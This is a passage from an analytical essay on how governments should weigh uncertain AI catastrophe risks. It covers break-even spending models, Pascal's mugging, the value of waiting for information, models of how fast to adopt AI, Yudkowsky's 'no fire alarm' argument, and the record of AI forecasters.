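Optimal spending is lower when the money is very ineffective, because it achieves little, and when it is very effective, because less is needed. If society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending rises to 29.5%.

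The model also has a break-even probability, below which society should spend nothing. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar is worth spending only if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is what society would pay to get rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main version these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. The initial risk could therefore fall to about a third of 1% before the best spending reached zero. If the money worked only a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing on a 1% risk.

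Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges, including 0% to 2% for the risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit for the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations where optimal spending was zero fell to 13%.

The average of the best budgets across the simulations is not generally the best budget under uncertainty. In each simulation, society knows the true values and spends the right amount for them, but a real government has to choose one budget without knowing those values.

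A bigger difficulty is that Jones had to assume how much spending would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. There is no record of what effect large sums have, and a government that tried to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety research next year would quickly run out of people who know how to do it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The model gives a strong reason to think that a 1% risk is large enough to justify serious spending if there is something useful to buy, but it can't be used to determine whether there is.

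### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The break-even probability falls as the possible loss grows. Jeffrey gives a light-hearted example from Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates defends the search for knowledge even though it may fail. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, the search is rational even if the chance of success is only about 0.1%.

Pascal's mugging takes this reasoning to an extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God because the reward would be infinite. An unarmed stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use magical powers to return $1,000 trillion tomorrow. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected return is $1,000, so by the formula you should pay. If you say your credence is a thousand times lower, he can offer a million times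 as much.

Almost everyone thinks paying would be absurd. One response is that your credence that the promise will be kept should fall as the promise grows, since promising a larger sum takes no more effort. That helps only if your credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it isn't obvious why it always should.

In 2019 Bradley Monton proposed a simpler solution, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. People who always follow the expected value can end up poor after a series of bets they were almost certain to lose. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon had already suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a middle-aged man's chance of dying within a day, and healthy men don't worry about that.

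Ignoring small probabilities avoids Pascal's mugging but creates other problems. Any exact cut-off is arbitrary, and a tiny change in the evidence can move a danger below it, so that people go from spending a great deal on guarding against that danger to spending nothing.

The answer also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Somebody who ignores 1,000 separate routes to catastrophe because each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance ignores a total risk of about 1%. Small risks also add up over time, so a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to about a 67% chance over 30 years. A defender of the rule can answer that people should add up related risks before ignoring any, but then she has to say which risks are related.

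Current forecasts about AI are far above this range. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even Davidson's lowest figure for AGI by 2036 was 1%, which is 100 times Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000. These numbers may be badly wrong, but somebody who thinks so should argue for a lower number. Calling the forecasts a Pascal's mugging doesn't do that, because it assumes that the probability is tiny.

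Some arguments for acting on the forecasts do come closer to the mugger's. Longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future, sometimes count the trillions of people who might live if humanity survives. A loss that large would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today that might reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think this reasoning goes too far to guide a democratic government. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's main result doesn't depend on valuing future generations either.

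A single programme may also make only a tiny difference to a risk that is not itself tiny. Suppose that a billion-dollar safety programme lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.999%. That difference, 1 in 100,000, is small enough to ignore under Buffon's rule. Yet for 340 million Americans it is equivalent to saving 3,400 lives on average, worth $34 billion at the regulators' value. A government would gladly pay $1 billion for a road safety programme that saved as many lives. The main difficulty is finding out whether the AI programme lowers the risk by that amount, because nobody can measure its effect by counting extinctions.

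## Whether to act now or wait for better evidence

The break-even formula compares acting now with never acting. Often a government or company can instead wait and act later if the danger looks real. Waiting avoids adopting a measure that turns out to be unnecessary, but acting later may prevent less of the harm.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. Acting now costs 8 and removes 80% of the loss, so the expected total is

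8 + 0.2 × 20 = 12

Doing nothing has an expected total of 20, so acting now is better than never acting. But suppose a perfect signal will later show whether the event is coming. Someone who waits for it pays the 8 only if it is. If late action still removes 80% of the loss, the expected total is

0.2 × (8 + 20) = 5.6

If late action removes only 30% of the loss, the total is 0.2 × (8 + 70) = 15.6, and acting at once would have been better. Waiting is better as long as late action removes more than 48%.

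More generally, if early action removes a fraction r of the loss and late action removes a fraction r′, waiting for a perfect signal is better when

pL(r − r′) < (1 − p)C

Waiting is better when the expected extra harm from acting late is less than the expected money saved if the event never comes. A higher probability of the event raises the expected harm and lowers the expected savings, so the case for waiting weakens quickly. At a probability of 50%, waiting is better only if late action would prevent more than 72% of the loss. At 10%, that threshold falls to 8%.

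The value of information is how much it improves the expected result of a decision. If late action works as well as early action, the perfect signal cuts the expected total from 12 to 5.6, so it is worth 6.4, which is the most anyone should spend on the monitoring that produces it.

Real signals can be wrong. Suppose a signal appears 80% of the time when the event is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't. Someone who waits for it will sometimes act on a false alarm and sometimes get no warning.

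| Choice | Expected total if late action removes 80% | Expected total if late action removes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 20 | 20 |
| Act now | 12 | 12 |
| Wait for a perfect signal | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| Wait for the imperfect signal | 9.1 | 17.1 |

With the imperfect signal, waiting wins only if late action removes more than 62% of the loss, instead of 48%.

A less reliable signal can be of no use to the decision. If it appeared 60% of the time when the event was coming and 30% of the time when it wasn't, its absence would lower the probability of the event only from 20% to 12.5%. That is still above the break-even probability of 10% for this action, so a person who could still remove 80% of the loss should act whether or not the signal appeared, and has no reason to wait for it. Before asking for another study, a minister should ask which results would change her decision.

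### Option value and irreversible choices

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. If a government builds a dam in a wild valley, it can't get the valley back, but if it leaves the valley alone, it can still build the dam next year. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed such choices, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

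Suppose the dam would bring benefits of 4 in the first period and 10 in the second. The wild valley has a 30% chance of being worth 30 in the second period, perhaps because it contains a valuable plant, and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. If the government will learn nothing more, it should build now and collect 14. If biologists will find out what the valley is worth before the second period, the government should wait. It then has a 70% chance of building the dam and gaining 10, and a 30% chance of keeping a valley worth 30, which comes to 16 on average.

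Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Without the biologists, an untouched valley would be worth 10 to the government, because the best it could do later would be to build the dam anyway. With them, the untouched valley is worth 16, so its option value is 6. These figures are all simple averages, so option value matters even if the government isn't cautious.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the valley example, the biologists' work improves the government's result only from 14 to 16, because using it means giving up the dam's first 4.

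Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, takes up how their option value relates to the older one. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build, and next year the company will learn whether it is worth 150 or 70, with equal chances. Building now brings an expected profit of 10. Waiting and building only in the good case brings 25, minus whatever the company loses by starting a year late. So a company can be right to postpone a factory that it expects to be profitable. (A company can also pay to keep a choice open, for example by reserving computing capacity that it may not need.)

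This argument can also count against restricting a technology, because the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as the OECD points out. People often use it in favour of restriction, since the harm may be permanent and the restriction seems easy to lift. But if a rule makes companies build testing facilities that have no other use, they can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and if a rule delays a medical treatment, the resulting deaths are permanent. A bad rule may also survive because officials owe their jobs to it, or because large companies like the trouble it causes their smaller rivals.

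"Choose whatever you can undo" is therefore good advice only when one choice is clearly easier to undo than the other. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, is close to permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer that waits three months loses that time but can still publish. Both halting development for ten years and continuing it risk large irreversible losses, so the right choice depends on how likely each loss is and whether people will learn anything important before it happens.

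### Lead time and the Collingridge dilemma

Late action often fails because measures have a lead time, the delay between deciding on a measure and its taking effect. If training enough inspectors takes five years and a clear sign of danger comes three years before the danger itself, a government that waits for the sign will be two years late. It can wait much longer before adopting a safeguard that it can switch on in a week.

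Some measures work only if people take them early. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, discusses the danger that AI will produce convincing forgeries of historical records. He suggests a digital library that gives today's records a time stamp nobody can alter, so that people in twenty years could check whether a document existed before the forgeries did. A library started in twenty years couldn't do this, because its time stamps wouldn't show which documents existed today.

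Preparation can also make waiting safer. In the example above, waiting cost 15.6 when late action removed only 30% of the loss. Suppose that spending 1 now on draft rules and trained staff would let late action remove 70%. The expected total would be

1 + 0.2 × (8 + 30) = 8.6

which is better than acting now or waiting unprepared. A law that makes companies report what their models can do might help in another way, by producing the signal sooner.

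In 1980 David Collingridge described a problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that still limits how much preparation can do. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is about how strong the evidence is when a decision is made. But society also loses control while the evidence improves, as Collingridge pointed out, so r′ keeps falling in the waiting example.

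Gans argues that competition and the race to beat benchmarks push AI developers towards a few designs, and that by the time a harm appears, it may be too late to switch to a safer one. He cites research showing that military needs shaped early design choices in nuclear power, which the industry then kept. He proposes funding some of the designs that companies are neglecting. That would keep alternatives available without anyone having to predict which harm will occur, although governments would have to pay for many designs they never use.

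### Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, calculate how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove very harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors that have already switched can't switch back. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

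In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster is slightly reassuring, and after t such years Bayes' rule gives a probability of

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

That is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when its gain this year is larger than

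μ × λ × η × (what it would lose by getting stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance of its arriving if it is, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. With η at one half, their product is initially 0.5% a year. That is a small annual chance of an enormous loss, since the damage is one to five times the sector's output and continues forever.

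The safest sectors therefore switch first and the others follow slowly. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the last sectors should switch after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, they should switch after almost 60 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its damage is assumed to grow along with its abilities. They discount the future at 4% a year, so permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times its first-year amount, while damage that grows by 3.8% adds up to 500 times. The benefits grow too, but a sector that waits a few years to adopt the technology loses little of them.

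The 60-year figure therefore depends on the assumption that the damage is permanent and keeps growing. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement leads to faster adoption. They also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse, and they urge caution about their conclusions. The model doesn't support a halt to development either. It assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so it only addresses when to start using it.

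Gans challenges Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. In their model, people learn about the danger as time passes, at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". He thinks that people often have to use AI widely to find out what it does. For example, a laboratory study might show that chatbots make students less motivated for a term, but not how schools and students would adapt over ten years. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to judge without real use.

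His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the scale of adoption, so using it in half the economy gives a 50% chance. Suppose, for illustration and ignoring discounting, that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 30. A government that considers only one period should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below a third.

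Suppose the chance that AI is harmful is 40%. Full adoption then has an expected result of 10 − 12 = −2 in the first period, but by the end of that period the government will know whether AI is harmful. If it can undo the adoption, it has a 60% chance of continuing safely and gaining 10 in the second period, and a 40% chance of stopping and getting nothing. The second period is therefore worth 6 on average, and the two periods together are worth 4. So the government should adopt AI quickly despite the expected loss in the first period, because it learns whether AI is harmful by adopting it.

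If a government can't undo the adoption of AI, the prospect of learning more about the harm can either reduce or increase how much it should adopt at first. At a 30% chance of harm, a government that expected to learn nothing would adopt AI fully, but one that expected to learn should start at about 58% of full scale and expand if no harm appears. At 35%, it should start at about 46%, whereas without learning it would not start at all. Above roughly 38%, it should not adopt AI.

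| How people learn about harm | If they can undo adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| From using AI | Adopt faster | Slower if adoption already looked worthwhile, faster if it looked slightly too risky |
| From laboratory tests or the passing of time | No change | Slower if adoption already looked worthwhile, otherwise no change |

The table compares each case with one in which people learn nothing.

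The two models disagree mainly because they describe different harms. Gans's reasoning suits harms that appear gradually and that people can survive, such as cheating in schools. A city could let some of its schools use a chatbot, watch the results and withdraw it if necessary. His reasoning is a poor guide to loss of control or a pathogen that AI helped to design, because people might discover the danger only through the catastrophe itself, with no later chance to use what they learned. Gans notes that fears of catastrophe are mostly about AGI, not the AI he has in mind. Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning suits dangers that testers can find before release, though in their model testers can't get an answer sooner by working harder.

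### Whether decisive evidence will arrive in time

Anyone who recommends waiting for a clear sign assumes there will be one, but Yudkowsky argued that there won't be in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017).

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people in this position believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

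In his view, nothing will do this for AGI, because every sign will be open to dispute. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. People can always explain the next achievement the same way.

Yudkowsky doubts that experts will see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argues that if the people closest to success can be so wrong, everyone else will have even less warning. At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two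 years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative suggestions.

The historical examples are less convincing than they look, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the experts were too pessimistic. Early forecasts of human-level AI were too optimistic. The silence at the conference is better evidence, because it suggests that the panelists had no detailed model of progress to support their confidence. The lack of such a model would also undermine confident claims that AGI is near.

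Grace (2021), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people react too little. But she denies that people need an alarm to overcome that fear, or that fire alarms work that way. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though the fire alarm was ringing. She thinks real alarms help mostly by waking people up, or because somebody in authority will be angry with anyone who stays.

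She argues that people usually respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anybody else can smell something, another goes to look, and the group becomes more worried as it learns more. In the case of the ozone layer, a small group of scientists was investigating before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, also began with a few people, and other scientists opposed them until the end. She advises people to keep reading the evidence and correct for their bias towards staying calm, rather than act immediately on the grounds that no alarm will ever come.

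A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong version of Grace's essay, replied that alarms may well be rare for most dangers, but that this is the problem, because without a signal to everybody at once that it is time to act, groups may act too late. Grace's examples show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they can do it fast enough, and she admits that the usual process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge of AI.

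Events since 2017 partly support both sides. Yudkowsky predicted that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still point out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots now can, but people still disagree about how near AGI is. METR's study of Anthropic did not settle this either, because critics could explain its data in other ways. But it changed some forecasts, so Yudkowsky went too far when he wrote that people would probably remain in the same state of knowledge until very near the end.

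The lack of an alarm also matters more for some actions than for others. A government that needs only a 10% probability to justify safeguards can act while others are still arguing. A worldwide halt requires convincing many governments at about the same time, so it would be affected most if Yudkowsky is right that there will be no alarm.

Grace suggests a step that could help, which is to build a fire alarm and decide in advance what to do when it rings. People can make that decision calmly, long before the danger, when being cautious doesn't make them look frightened. For AI, a government could choose a test result now to serve as the alarm and agree on the response. Somebody would still dispute whether it was the right result, but they would have to do so before they knew who would be inconvenienced.

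### Which findings would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which future events would be most informative about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. Then they asked which events would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened.

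McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much each forecaster expected to learn from each question.

An event that would greatly change a forecast can still score badly on this measure if it is very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and would raise this to 20% after some event, but gives the event only a 1% chance. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should fall only to about 0.8%, so she will almost certainly learn very little by waiting.

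The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the researchers' questions were nine times as informative on average. Among those with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

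| Question | Share of the maximum possible information |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Does AI take away many people's money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030? | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI that seeks power by 2050? | 1.59% |
| Does it become feasible to make pathogens that could cause extinction? | 1.37% |
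| Best of the popular questions: does a large effort to align superhuman AI succeed? | 0.28% |

Even the best question provides only about 6% of the information needed to fully settle whether AI will cause extinction, so the superforecasters did not expect any one of these events to resolve it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that no single sign will be decisive, but Grace would also expect it if evidence builds up in small pieces.

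The two questions at the top are about harm that has already happened. The second counts only events as serious as AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, or preventing at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A government that waits for this kind of evidence will be warned only after people have been harmed. The experts gave more weight to questions about AI's abilities and whether developers had aligned it. Testers might be able to answer those questions before anyone was hurt, but the answers would do less to persuade the superforecasters.

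Only eight people answered most questions, so these rankings could easily change in a larger study. All the experts were very worried about AI (their average estimate for extinction was 17%) and the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so nobody can tell whether the groups differed because of their training or their starting opinions. Participants also had to make quick judgements about very unlikely events many decades away. The comparison with the forecasting websites also favoured the new method, because people had written the popular questions to be interesting in themselves, not to shed light on extinction.

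McCaslin and colleagues measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. Researchers can first compare the two around 2030, when the earliest questions have answers. The study's scores also don't measure whether an answer would move anyone past the threshold for a particular action.

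## Deciding when the probabilities are disputed

The break-even formula requires a probability, or at least a range entirely above or below the threshold. People who have studied the question for months give probabilities of human extinction from AI that differ by a factor of a hundred. Some critics think governments should ignore such figures. Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing when only a wide range is available.

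### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on these forecasts. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everybody would ask for the evidence. They think people have forgotten to do the same with AI forecasts.

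Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count past cases, as insurers do, which requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the new one. This works well for car accidents, since choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%. Even a Greek exit from the euro, which had never happened, resembled other withdrawals from international agreements. But Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing resembles extinction from AI, and that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

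A scientist can also calculate a probability from a tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often one large enough to cause a global catastrophe will occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but that comparison is unreliable and can't be used to estimate the probability of losing control of AI.

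That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to extinction. They also compare two hypothetical forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still say 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

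Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

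The rest of their argument is political. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that reasonable people can accept. If it bans the open release of AI models, companies and users lose something immediately, and the government has to explain why. Citing a 10% probability without explaining it doesn't meet that requirement. METR's redacted study has the same problem. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that hardly anyone knows how convincing the study's data are. A minister who restricted AI because of that study could not show the public what had persuaded METR.

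Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 because they thought talk of extinction probabilities was influencing policy more than ever. In a new preface, they maintain that the estimates are no more rigorous than in 2024, but they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They approve of numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They object to probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI, so their criticism does not apply to forecasts of test scores, revenue or jobs, which people can check.

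Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasts of AGI use definitions that are too easy to meet. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the definition required only good results in graduate exams.

### What the critics have to estimate themselves

A government that rejects a safeguard also relies on an estimate, even if it never writes one down. If the safeguard has a break-even probability of 1%, rejecting it makes sense only if the danger is less likely than that or the safeguard works less well than its supporters think.

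A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about existential risk, supported by no better reference class or theory than the forecasts they reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof is unequal. They say people who want to restrict freedom must justify their probabilities, so they treat the possibility that forecasters underestimate the danger as outside the essay's scope. This principle is reasonable for a ban on open models, but it has much less force against paying for research or training inspectors, which restricts almost nobody. People whom a company exposes to a danger can also ask the company for its reasons, and "nobody can estimate the risk" is a weak reason.

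The statistical argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that only a few of the questions are about rare events, when testers could make all of them about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each. If she is right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. A few hundred questions are therefore enough to detect an overestimate this large, though this would still not prove that anyone's judgement about rare events extends to AI.

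Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules push estimates up. One popular rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so a forecaster who is unsure of the probability will report the average of the values she has in mind, and a few high values can raise that average a lot. But the break-even formula needs this average. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, she should put the overall probability at about 5%.

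Another reader pointed out that a forecast of extinction from AI includes a guess about how much people will do to prevent it, a problem that better forecasting skill would not fix. One forecaster may give 1% and another 10% only because the first expects better safety work. Similarly, if people would certainly deflect any large asteroid, the chance of a deadly impact is close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be foolish. A government considering a safety measure therefore needs two probabilities, one with the measure and one without it.

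Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 3% as a measurement, and that a minister who quotes it should be able to explain it. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, so their argument is not a reason to replace 3% with zero.

### How well forecasters have done on AI

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had assigned probabilities of 21–44% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters 7–20%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had assigned a probability of 8.6% and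 superforecasters 2.3%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. So they don't seem to underestimate new technology in general.

An earlier test of AI forecasts had similar results. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI performance on some benchmarks far exceeded what most forecasters thought likely. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

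The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel has repeated the error. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This miss of almost five years is less striking than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

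*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake, predicting faster measurable progress in 2025 than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that this progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

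The grade has a wide margin of error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the project's published graph of time horizons, which contained an error, but 104% of the pace on a corrected version. The forecasters also graded their own predictions. The scenario was not exactly a forecast, either. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that detail makes any story less likely to come true.

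| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| XPT experts | The same | 8.6% chance | The same | Too slow |
| Expert panel | Hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Public survey on AI in 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
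| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |

At the start of 2025, respondents to the public survey in the table predicted fairly well how AI would develop that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmarks overall, but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

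Since then, the evidence on whether AI is keeping pace with *AI 2027* has been mixed. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's study that AI's speedup of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario, while on Naam's data about real tasks AI had fallen further behind it. Forecasters have also moved their dates back and forth. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his from about 2027 to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median for an AI that replaces a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These dates are for different events, and forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a government that rewrote a five-year programme to fit his latest date would have had to start again at least twice in a year.

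Across all the XPT questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was. So although the experts did better on AI, the results don't support trusting their 3% for extinction more than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Short-run accuracy might not carry over to long-run forecasts. Most of the scored questions were about quantities that change gradually or about unlikely events that didn't happen, so individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Neither method helps much with an event that would happen once, if at all. A forecaster who knows how fast test scores rise also may not know whether developers can control a system that gets full marks. Underestimating AI's abilities is therefore a mistake about only one part of the argument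 for danger, and the other parts remain untested.

The record does justify some changes. Planners should expect AI to do better on tests than the median expert predicts, and should be less ready to assume that it will transform ordinary work as quickly as a dramatic scenario describes. They should also use a group's median forecast instead of one favourite forecaster's, since the XPT's medians were much more accurate than its individual participants.

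### Rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and would avert a loss of 10 if a danger is real, so its break-even probability is 20%. Well-informed people put the probability of the danger anywhere between 1% and 50%, and nobody can narrow the range.

An official who tries to be fair by splitting the difference between disputed probabilities may decide the outcome by the choice of average. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, which favours the safeguard. The geometric mean is about 7%, seven times the lowest figure and a seventh of the highest, which favours doing without it.

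Economists and philosophers have proposed rules that use the whole range of disputed probabilities. The expected totals below include only the loss that the safeguard would avert.

| Choice | Expected total at 1% | Expected total at 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Do without it | 0.1 | 5 | 3 |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized the worst-case expected value rule in 1989. Under this rule, we calculate each choice's expected result using the probability that is worst for that choice, then take the choice with the best result. Here the worst expected total loss is 2 with the safeguard and 5 without it, so the government should adopt the safeguard. This rule is less extreme than considering only the worst outcome, which would mean accepting a loss of 2 to avoid a loss of 10 even if the chance of the larger loss were one in a million.

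The rule still uses only the highest credible estimate. If that estimate were 15%, then under the rule the government should do nothing, but if one more expert then said 25%, it should act. The decision therefore depends heavily on whose estimates count as credible.

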